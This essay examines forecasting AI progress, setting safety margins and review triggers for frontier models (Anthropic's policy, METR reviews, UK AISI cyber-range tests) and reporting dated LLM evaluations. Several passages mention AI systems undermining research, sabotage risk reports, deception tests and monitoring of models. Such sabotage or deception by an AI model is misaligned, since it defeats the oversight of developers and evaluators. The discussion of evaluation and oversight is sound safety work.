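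Direct evidence on use is therefore valuable. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults. One in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1%. This shows that AI has taken over some tasks, but a colleague who loses one task usually still has a job.

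*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how researchers at AI companies spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing and other capital, and how often AI systems undermine the research process. It recommends using several measures together because each can mislead. For example, if AI were replacing researchers, one would expect computing to take a growing share of the budget, but that share would also grow if chips became more expensive.

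### Whether "if" turns into "when"

Some philosophers object to this kind of reasoning altogether. In *If and Then* (2007), a critique of ethical debates about nanotechnology, Alfred Nordmann argued that writers on speculative ethics tend to begin with "if this becomes possible" and then discuss the consequences as though the condition had been met. Readers feel they have to respond to something that may never happen, and have less attention left for the problems they already have.

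O'Neill and colleagues write that it "remains to be seen" whether METR's trend applies to real-world tasks. Near the end, they state that "AGI is coming, and society is dangerously unprepared," without having shown in between that the trend does apply.

In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that if ethicists refused to discuss anything speculative, new research would proceed without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical questions would be off limits. She argued that ethicists should focus on how much is at stake, which can't be judged just by whether an issue is current or likely to arise.

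Roache seems right that refusing to speculate is no solution, especially for AI. Someone who declined in June 2026 to consider a score of 40% on the Remote Labor Index would have had reason to regret it within five months. But Roache's answer doesn't remove the danger Nordmann describes, and high stakes probably make it worse, because a frightening scenario is easier to remember than its conditions. The practical remedy is to repeat the condition in the conclusion. Nordmann's worry about wasted attention is also weaker for a quick analysis such as a break-even calculation, which takes an afternoon.

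### Slow adoption and AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object that capability is the wrong thing to project. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them are separate stages, each with its own limits. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation and caution slow adoption further. They therefore favour policies that make society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

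This is a strong objection to any analysis that infers economic effects directly from benchmark scores, and Epoch's results support it. The objection is weaker for users who face few of these obstacles. A hacker doesn't need a regulator's approval, and AI companies can adopt their own models on the day they finish training them. If METR is right in estimating that AI helped double the speed of progress at Anthropic, that would be an example of very fast adoption.

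Growth paths also matter when adoption is slow. Suppose the company in the example needs 18 months to reorganise before it can use AI. If it starts only after AI passes the break-even point, the total cost on the logistic path is about $281,000, which is more than the $270,000 three-year contract. If it starts preparing now, and preparation costs nothing, the total is about $251,000. With a long delay, the company has to decide earlier, when it has less evidence and depends more on a forecast.

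### Whether a set of scenarios can justify anything

With enough scenarios to choose from, an analyst could defend any conclusion, for example by leaving out the fast-growth scenarios to justify the three-year contract, or the plateau to sell AI.

Adding scenarios can be just as misleading. Suppose the company adds a path on which the AI reaches 100% after one month. The largest regret of the one-year contracts rises from $15,000 to about $36,000, while that of the option with no commitment stays at $30,000. The recommendation therefore switches to no commitment because of one extreme path that nobody has shown to be likely. Regret also depends on which options are on the list, so adding a bad option that happens to do well on one path can change the ranking of the others.

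The best defence is to check each path against past benchmark results. The jump from 20% to 85% in six months multiplies the odds of success by about 23. On the Remote Labor Index the odds rose 16-fold in five months, so a jump of roughly this size has happened. Going from 20% to 100% in a month has no precedent among the benchmarks described here, and a company that includes it should explain why. The plateau also needs a reason, such as a known shortage of chips or a task on which several generations have made no progress.

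It also helps to choose the growth paths before calculating any costs, and to report the path on which the recommendation does worst. The one-year contracts do worst on the plateau or the straight line, where the company pays $15,000 for flexibility it never uses.

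## Setting safety margins and review triggers for high-stakes decisions

The company with one-year contracts can correct a wrong guess at the next renewal. An AI developer that wrongly decides its models are safe to use may not get that chance, because a model that can help someone build a weapon could do the damage before the next test. The developer's conclusion has to stay true until then, even as its models improve, so the developer has to act while their capabilities are still well below the level it fears.

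### How large the margin has to be

The danger threshold is the level of capability at which serious harm becomes realistic unless the developer adds stronger safeguards. The alarm level is a lower level at which the developer has to start acting. The margin is the danger threshold divided by the alarm level.

Suppose a developer's best model passes a test with a time horizon just under the alarm level A, and the next test is t months away. If the horizon doubles every d months, the developer's newest model could reach A × 2^(t/d) by then. Better elicitation, such as an improved harness, could multiply that by a further factor e. The decision is safe only if the result stays below the danger threshold T:

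A × 2^(t/d) × e < T, which is the same as T/A > 2^(t/d) × e.

So the margin must exceed the growth expected before the next test, multiplied by the gain from better elicitation. (If the margin is measured in doublings, the two parts add up instead.)

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about 3.2-fold (2^(6/3.6)) between tests held every six months. Suppose the danger threshold is 160 hours and better elicitation could add another 50% (both figures are invented). The safety margin must then be a factor of about 4.8, so the alarm level is about 34 hours. The best public models, at up to 27 hours, would pass, but at the current pace they would reach the alarm level about five weeks later.

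The growth part of the margin rises quickly when tests are far apart:

| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.9 months | 2.0 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

A developer can also use the rule to work out how often to test for a given margin. A margin of 3 and an elicitation factor of 1.5 leave room for one doubling between tests. On METR's original trend, the developer could test every seven months, but now it has to test every 3.6 months.

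A decision about one fixed snapshot needs only the elicitation part of the safety margin, since the model doesn't change. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, other people can keep improving the harness for years, and nobody can recall the model.

The 3.2 is a central forecast, so actual growth could easily exceed it. In the 2025 forecasting survey, progress on one benchmark ran at 1.93 times the expected pace. If the same happened here, growth would be 9.3 instead of 3.2. Where underestimating growth would be catastrophic, the safety margin should be based on the fast end of the forecast range.

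### Delays, noise and tests that run out

The interval in the formula has to run from one test's cut-off date until the safeguards that follow the next test are working. If those safeguards take two months to install, the invented case needs a margin of 7 instead of 4.8, and the alarm level falls to 23 hours, which public models have already passed.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, on the dangers of its own models, shows how delays add up. It covered models as of 15 July and was published on 14 August. METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November, almost four months after the cut-off, which is about one doubling at METR's rate.

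Measurement error also uses up the margin. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, well below an alarm level of 34 hours, but the upper end of its interval is nearly twice the alarm level. A cautious developer would therefore treat the result as an alarm.

A test also has to be hard enough to measure ability at the alarm level. METR's older tasks, for example, couldn't have shown whether a model had reached 34 hours. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction because its best task-based evaluations had also saturated.

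Testing more often can lead to rushed tests, which may miss what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) reports in the update log for its safety policy that it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid hurried elicitation. Some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

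That trade looks worse now than it did then. With a seven-month doubling time, capability grew by a factor of 1.35 in the extra three months, so elicitation had to uncover at least that much hidden capability to compensate. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the factor is 1.8. A gain that large is still possible, since OpenAI multiplied the odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 by about four by changing two settings, but a developer should be able to show that the extra time produces it.

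### A failure that lasted a few months

It's especially risky to base a decision on a finding that models can't do something. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to break into the most difficult range, a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in.

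On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both newer OpenAI models had compromised the hardest range in every completed run, without human help. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a set-up mistake gave them extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could do the same to a company whose security team is watching. But anyone whose plans for 2027 assumed that models fail on such networks would have had to redo them.

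Repeated failures are weak evidence of how close a model is to succeeding. If a model fails all of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. And if the true rate is zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. Recording how far each attempt got helps, because a model that completes 25 of 30 steps before failing is much closer to the danger threshold than one that stops at the third.

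A developer also needs to know what evidence of safety it will rely on once it can no longer point to a model's limited abilities. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic accepts that an argument that the risk of AI sabotage is low may at first rest mainly on those limits, but it expects to need other evidence later, such as monitoring of what the models do and tests of whether they tend to deceive. Collecting that evidence takes time, so developers have to start before a review is triggered.

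Safeguards need retesting as well. The August report disclosed that a gap in one of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A safety margin based on a working filter would have been wrong for that whole period.

### What company frameworks and the EU code require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework*. Developers can also voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to show that they comply with the AI Act.

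Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The comparison below therefore holds only for the versions named in it.

| Document | Forecasts | Testing and reporting | What triggers action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Expecting a doubled pace of progress can be enough to meet the threshold for automated research | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, as set in version 3.0 | Meeting a capability threshold |
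| OpenAI (April 2025) | The framework covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Before such deployments, with no fixed interval | "High" capability calls for safeguards before release, "Critical" also during development |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | An alert threshold signals that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next test | "Regularly", with no fixed interval | Reaching the alert threshold leads to a response plan |
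| EU code (July 2025) | Companies estimate when they will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far | Before release and at trigger points the company sets, with reports on the most capable models updated at least every six months | Risk that the company can't justify as acceptable |

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the closest of these to the formula's alarm level. The EU code is closest to the margin rule, because companies following it are expected to allow for capability gains after the assessment and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. But neither document gives a number, so two companies could follow the same one and use margins of 1.5 and 10.

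Earlier versions were more specific. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold safety buffer, but the company admitted in October 2024 that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It also said its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence, though quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Dropping a number that nobody could justify was honest, but it made the rules vaguer as growth was speeding up.

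Calendar intervals also poorly suit the way developers now work. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. At least two of them arrived after the August report's cut-off, and a single six-month interval could have contained all three. The review period should start when a new model goes into wide internal use, because the model can help with research months before its public release.

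### How Anthropic's threshold came to be met

Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities, with automation plausibly explaining a substantial part of the increase.

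Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If training computation normally grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two years of that is 9 × 9, so doubling the rate would require an 81-fold gain in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because an experiment that takes half as long to write may still have to wait for a training run.

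The August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true one could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

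In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger.

An earlier disagreement came in May, when METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same risk. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey, and said the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully. By autumn, METR's own evidence pointed to that kind of speed-up. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

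Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said that the threshold had been met. In an amended S-1, the filing for its stock-market listing, it said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. If the policy had covered only observed results, without the words "or expect", the company could have kept waiting.

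The warning came before the danger, but if METR's suspicion about the July models is correct, it came nearly four months after models had crossed the threshold Anthropic set.

The response to an alarm matters as much as its timing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which it describes as "no hard commitments". The goals include unconventional security projects against the best-equipped attackers and comprehensive logging of AI development work. If a security project takes a year and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the developer needs a tenfold margin for that project alone.

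### The cost of false alarms and late ones

If the alarm level is too low, the developer takes precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Users then wait longer for useful models, and some of them would have used those models to find and fix security flaws. Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously after several false ones. If the alarm level is too high, the developer discovers the danger only after the models have reached it.

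A simple calculation helps to decide when a precaution is worthwhile. If the precaution costs C, the harm would cost H and the precaution would prevent a share s of it, acting pays when the probability of harm exceeds

C / (s × H).

Suppose a month of restricted access costs $50 million and would prevent half of a $10 billion harm (invented figures). The break-even probability is 1%, so the policy would break even if 99 alarms in 100 were false. A precaution that costs $2 billion and prevents the same harm needs a probability of 40%. For harms such as a pandemic, no estimate of the size of the harm is reliable, but the calculation still shows that cheap precautions should have a much lower alarm threshold than expensive ones.

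It makes sense to have several alarm levels. At the lowest, a developer might test every month and limit who can use the newest model, and at a higher level it might stop using the model internally until new safeguards work. Anthropic's policy mentions possible earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but version 3.4 doesn't add any for automated research.

The company did something similar in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When it is uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold and the precaution takes little effort, acting as though it has is better than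 arguing about it for months.

Indicators that are quick to measure can also prompt a full test between scheduled ones. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index of the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out from a high-level instruction, under human oversight. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. With an alarm at 10% and a check every six months, Anthropic would have seen nothing unusual in February and found the index far past the alarm in August. Monthly checks would have caught the rise earlier. Because the index depends partly on AI systems judging AI-generated work, it is better suited to triggering a full test than to replacing one.

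For most high-stakes uses, then, a full retest should follow whichever of these comes first:

- a more capable model goes into wide use inside the company
- a cheap indicator passes a level chosen in advance
- a new harness or setting produces a gain larger than the elicitation factor in the margin
- the longest interval that the margin allows runs out

### Who chooses the forecast

A weakness of forecast-based triggers is that the developer usually makes the forecast. A company that wants to release a model can forecast slow progress, and one that wants to look responsible, or to protect itself against later claims by investors, can forecast fast progress. Outsiders can't easily show that either forecast was unreasonable.

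METR's main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. A developer that chose its assumption after seeing the results could therefore get an estimate above or below 2.

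The apparent size of an acceleration also depends on the baseline. A slow period before late 2025 may have made the later acceleration look larger than it was. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by also requiring a comparison with the fastest progress the company has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

Even with an agreed estimate of 1.9 and an agreed interval, whether the threshold has been met depends on the rule. It hasn't been met if the central estimate has to reach 2, and it's a long way off if the lower end of the interval has to. If the upper end is enough, it has been met. METR's staff didn't all interpret the evidence the same way. Thezvi reports that one of them, Ajeya Cotra, thought after reading the assessment and the policy that the threshold had already been crossed.

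Publishing the method, the baseline and the rule for uncertain results before the data arrive, as with the curves in *AI 2027*, is a better remedy than returning to triggers based only on observed results. Those triggers give no advance warning, and developers can still influence them by choosing when to test, which harness to use and how much effort to put into elicitation. For a catastrophic risk, the upper end of the interval seems the right choice, because a late alarm would do so much more harm than a false one.

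Someone outside the company should also make a forecast, and the stricter of the two forecasts could then set the date of the next test. As a precedent, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 that considered whether near-future models, as well as GPT-5, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

The reliability of an outside forecast depends on the evidence behind it. For the study of acceleration, METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews. Its other review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal report. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed both sections would miss this difference.

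Even when evaluators have good access, the public may see little of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but a developer can publish its safety margin, the growth rate it assumed and the date of its next test without revealing how it trains its models.

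## Reporting dated results and keeping them up to date

A safety margin comes with a deadline for the next test. Most published studies have no such deadline, and many don't even give the date of the test they report. Researchers can fix much of this in the wording. The imaginary diagnosis paper described earlier concluded that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis." A dated version might read (with invented scores):

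> On 14 January 2026, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 named the correct diagnosis in 41 of 100 written cases, compared with 70 for a panel of doctors. The team ran it once per case through OpenAI's API, without worked examples, tools or web search. The model has no reasoning mode.

This will still be true after GPT-4o mini is retired, and readers can see immediately that the team tested a small, old model and gave it no help. Iacono summarises the pattern as "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C". A title is too short to include all of that, but it can at least name the model.

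### What the checklists cover

Gringras and Salahshoor followed their audit of published evaluations with VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for authors. Its items cover:

- the exact model, how the researchers accessed it and when
- the model's tier, why they chose it, what kind of claim they are making and what they compared it with
- reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, harness and prompts
- the number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence

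They propose that journals reject a paper without review if it leaves out the model version, the kind of claim or the reasoning mode (where the model has one). Stating all three takes about two sentences. The kind of claim must also fit the model, so a paper on gpt-5.4-mini would fail if it claimed to describe the frontier, but could pass if it claimed to describe a model in everyday use.

Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled their rule for rejecting papers with the checklist's separate specification, which instead makes a missing model version or test date grounds for rejection. The date seems essential, because nobody can calculate the evaluation lag without it. Gringras and Salahshoor included reasoning mode because most recent papers omit it, but papers in their audit omitted tool use even more often.

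Medical researchers already had a longer checklist. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out 19 main items and 50 subitems, and plan to revise them regularly. TRIPOD-LLM has a category for ordinary tests of existing models, so Gringras and Salahshoor's statement that existing checklists don't apply to such tests isn't quite right in medicine. Fields such as law, programming and education do lack a checklist for them.

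| What a reader needs to know | VERSIO-AI | TRIPOD-LLM | Iacono's practices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which model | Exact identifier | Name, version and last date of training | Exact snapshot |
| When the test ran | Dates | Date, for closed models | Dates |
| Why this model | Tier, reason for choosing it and kind of claim | No item | Only the type of claim |
| Reasoning mode and tools | Separate items | Only prompts and settings in general | Both |
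| What has changed since | No item | Results from an updated model, if there are any | Note at acceptance, sentinel rerun and review trigger |
| Data, human graders and ethics | No item | Detailed items | Almost nothing |

A medical team could therefore use TRIPOD-LLM, add the VERSIO-AI items on tier, reasoning and tools, and follow Iacono for what happens after the test.

Authors often don't follow the reporting checklists they already have. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found that only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models and none gave its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that many left out details of the model and prompts. Some of these studies may predate the guideline.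 Another checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, came out in February 2026. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that medical guidelines already require enough detail about the model, and that journals only need to enforce them when authors submit papers.

Nobody has yet shown that any of these checklists improves decisions. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, which could show whether reporting has improved, but not whether VERSIO-AI was the reason. A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give some doctors the abstract with "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" and others the dated version, then ask both groups what they would expect from a current model.

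### Iacono's six practices

A complete description of the test still leaves the reader to find out what has happened since. Iacono recommends six practices that cover the whole life of a study:

1. Say what type of claim the paper makes, because a ranking needs updating sooner than a finding about people's trust.
2. Publish the "Model Facts", which include the snapshot, access route, dates, prompts, reasoning effort, tools, number of attempts and any model that served as a judge.
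3. When the journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and product changes, and say which conclusions they might affect.
4. If the main claim is important and likely to change, choose a small set of cases in advance for a sentinel rerun.
5. Leave the original analysis alone and publish each update as a separate, dated version, even if the result hasn't changed.
6. Date every result, and name the event or date that will trigger the next review.

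The note at acceptance takes the least work of these because it requires no new tests. Sentinel reruns are rare so far. Only three of the 40 papers in Iacono's collection had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

Iacono also applied the practices to the paper that proposes them, with mixed success. The paper has a review date and a note on two Google models announced after its data cutoff. But Iacono used ChatGPT to help produce it, and ChatGPT didn't show which snapshot or settings it was using. A researcher who needs complete Model Facts should probably use an API that accepts a dated identifier.

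For the sentinel set, Iacono suggests difficult cases, important failures and cases close to the threshold for a decision. Choosing only cases that the old model got wrong would make a newer model of the same ability seem to have improved. If a model gets each of 100 borderline cases right half the time, it will fail about 50 of them in the first test. If researchers rerun only those 50, the same model will pass about 25. Researchers can avoid this bias by having people rate the difficulty of the cases before any model sees them.

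### A completed statement

Suppose a clinic wants a model to pick out urgent messages from patients, and needs it to catch 95% of them. Researchers test Model A on 1,000 messages and find that it misses too many. Six months later a journal accepts their paper. Their model-currency statement, adapted from Iacono's template, could be (everything in it is invented):

> The team ran the tests between 2 and 6 March 2026 through the provider's API, using snapshot A-2026-01-20 at medium reasoning effort, without tools and with one attempt per message. The results apply to that snapshot and those settings. The main claim, that the model misses too many urgent messages to work unsupervised, is about current capability. The provider released Model B in July. On 10 September the team ran snapshot B-2026-07-08, with the same settings, on 120 sentinel messages chosen before the first test. Model B caught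 57 of the 60 urgent messages and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 60. Model A had caught 44 and wrongly flagged 9. The main claim may therefore no longer hold for the newest model. The team will repeat the full test by 31 December 2026, or sooner if the provider announces a retirement date for Model B.

The test includes 60 non-urgent messages because a model that flagged everything would catch every urgent one. Model B's score of 57 out of 60 is exactly 95%, but with so few messages, its true rate on cases like these could be from about 86% to 98%. The rerun is therefore a good reason to repeat the full test, but it isn't enough for the clinic to decide whether to use Model B.

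### Withdrawn models and saved outputs

A later team may be unable to run the old model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 uses of a named model in 5,242 papers. In 42% of cases, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. At least 170 of the papers used GPT-5, which OpenAI is due to retire on 11 December 2026.

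The 42% will probably rise, since GPT-4o, the second most common model in the collection, had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues checked. They recommend using open-weight models for work that has to stay reproducible for a long time, such as support for clinical guidelines, and storing a copy of the weights with the paper. That doesn't help a hospital that wants to know about the closed model it uses, but a team can include the same open model in every round as a fixed reference. If its score changes noticeably between rounds, something other than the model has probably changed.

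Dipankar Sarkar's self-audit, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, shows how quickly a study can become impossible to repeat. Sarkar tested fifteen open models through a commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By mid-August, the service had withdrawn ten of them, including the one in second place in the main ranking. Someone could still run the withdrawn models from their weights, but Sarkar can't verify that the service had used the same weights.

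The study remained checkable because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs. From these, Sarkar could compare the models' answers with the correct ones and recalculate the other results without rerunning any model. Sarkar writes that half of the paper would have been impossible to check from the summary tables alone.

One analysis in Sarkar's study is missing a model's outputs because Sarkar tested the model before adding the option to save them. An earlier version of the study reported that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible. Sarkar now suspects that the test software's 60-second time limit cut them off, but can't confirm this because the service has withdrawn the model. Researchers should therefore save failed attempts, error messages and time limits as well as answers. But even a complete archive can't show how a withdrawn model would have responded to a different prompt.

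### Trials and reviews that expect new models

A clinical trial can't start again whenever a company releases a model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers could name the newest available model when they register a trial and adapt from there, or treat the model as a replaceable component. The protocol would fix the patients, the task, the outcome, the rule for switching models and the checks a new model must pass first.

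Suppose one model improves treatment decisions by 4 percentage points during the first half of a trial, and its successor improves them by 10 points during the second half. The average of 7 points describes neither model, so the researchers would have to compare each model with control patients from the same months. Each result would then rest on half the patients and have a margin of error about 1.4 times as wide. Changing models during a trial is still only a proposal, without evidence that such trials give more useful answers.

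Reviews have a similar problem. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that medical reviews covered models about three and a half quarters older than those in ordinary studies. They published the code for their own review so that anyone can rerun it as new papers appear, but someone still has to maintain inputs such as the table of release dates. A review also can't be more current than the studies it collects, so if researchers keep testing GPT-4o, rerunning the code will still summarise results for an old model.

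Keeping the answers themselves current means repeating the experiments, as Queen and Zou did for 50 findings on 20 models. Their work is the best evidence so far that large-scale reruns are practical and can change what readers should believe. But they have published only one round, so it's too early to say whether anyone will keep such a project going for years.

### The cost of reruns and the temptation to pick results

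The cost of a rerun depends heavily on whether people have to grade each answer. In the invented clinic study, staff have already labelled the messages, so another run costs little more than the model's usage fees. If doctors had to grade 1,000 written replies at $20 each, a full rerun would cost $20,000 and a sentinel rerun of 120 replies would cost $2,400. Over six new models, full reruns would cost $120,000, while six sentinel reruns and one full rerun would cost $34,400.

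Ordinary research grants may not cover the cost of this work. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that only a few well-funded groups with close ties to industry will be able to test the strongest models properly, while everyone else uses older models that are free to access. They want funders to pay for model access and to make grants conditional on full reporting, though that wouldn't affect research done without a grant. They also mention that AI companies could subsidise academic access, which would lower researchers' costs but make them dependent on the companies whose products they test.

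Repeated testing also gives researchers more chances to get the result they want. If each rerun has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a change, six independent reruns have about a 26% chance of showing at least one false change. A critic of AI could stop updating the results while the model still fails, or a vendor could stop as soon as it passes.

Researchers can also combine old and new runs in more than one way. Sarkar had tested some models more than once and compared two reasonable rules for merging the results. Switching rules changed the figures for four of the eight models and moved the study's main percentage by about 7 points. Researchers should set the cases, the rule for choosing new models and the method of combining results before the first rerun, then publish every round.

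It also isn't known how often a small sentinel set produces the same result as a full rerun, which Iacono lists as an open question. Researchers who have already done a full rerun could answer it with little extra work by choosing a sentinel set without looking at the new results, then comparing the set's results with those of the full rerun.

### Whether journals are too slow

Some critics think that adding notes to papers and rerunning tests can't fix academic publishing. Prasad (2026), in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, discusses a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper comparing medical AI tools. The researchers had run their last tests in February, and Prasad calls the paper "already obsolete" and academic medicine "too slow to study these products".

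Four months is short for this literature, and Prasad doesn't show that the ranking had changed. But rankings are the kind of result most likely to change, so the complaint is reasonable for a doctor choosing a tool today. Prasad also argues that a tool's success will depend less on its accuracy than on its speed and access to patient records. If so, researchers could study how doctors use these tools in practice, and the findings would probably stay informative for longer than another accuracy table.

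In the Axios article, the law professor Julia Powles defends peer-reviewed studies on the grounds that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. This is too strong, since METR and the UK AI Security Institute also test models, but they concentrate on severe risks, and someone still has to find out whether a chatbot gives bad advice about diabetes. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist, says in the same article that companies spend their time fixing the problems others observe rather than doing this research. He also accepts that a new result can have "a very short shelf life".

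Both sides have a point, because independent testing doesn't have to wait for a journal. Iacono suggests that researchers post dated results, code and data as a preprint straight away, and use journal review for the claims they expect to last. Queen and Zou put their reruns directly on a website, and Turner thinks months of peer review would probably have made those reruns stale. But readers then get the results before anyone outside the team has looked for mistakes.

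Faster review could reduce that risk. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 expert reviews of research papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that three former journal editors, who judged ten pairs of reviews, preferred the AI review 87% of the time. One of the paper's proposals is to let an editor decide from the manuscript, an AI review and the author's reply. King imagines the process taking a week and a half.

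Ten pairs is a small sample. King and Worthington also cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, and they warn that AI reviews could push research towards conventional ideas. King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what counts as good science. The question matters most for the studies discussed here, because if Claude reviews a paper that reports Claude's failures, the review is not independent of Anthropic. For those papers, a journal should keep at least one human reviewer with no ties to the company.
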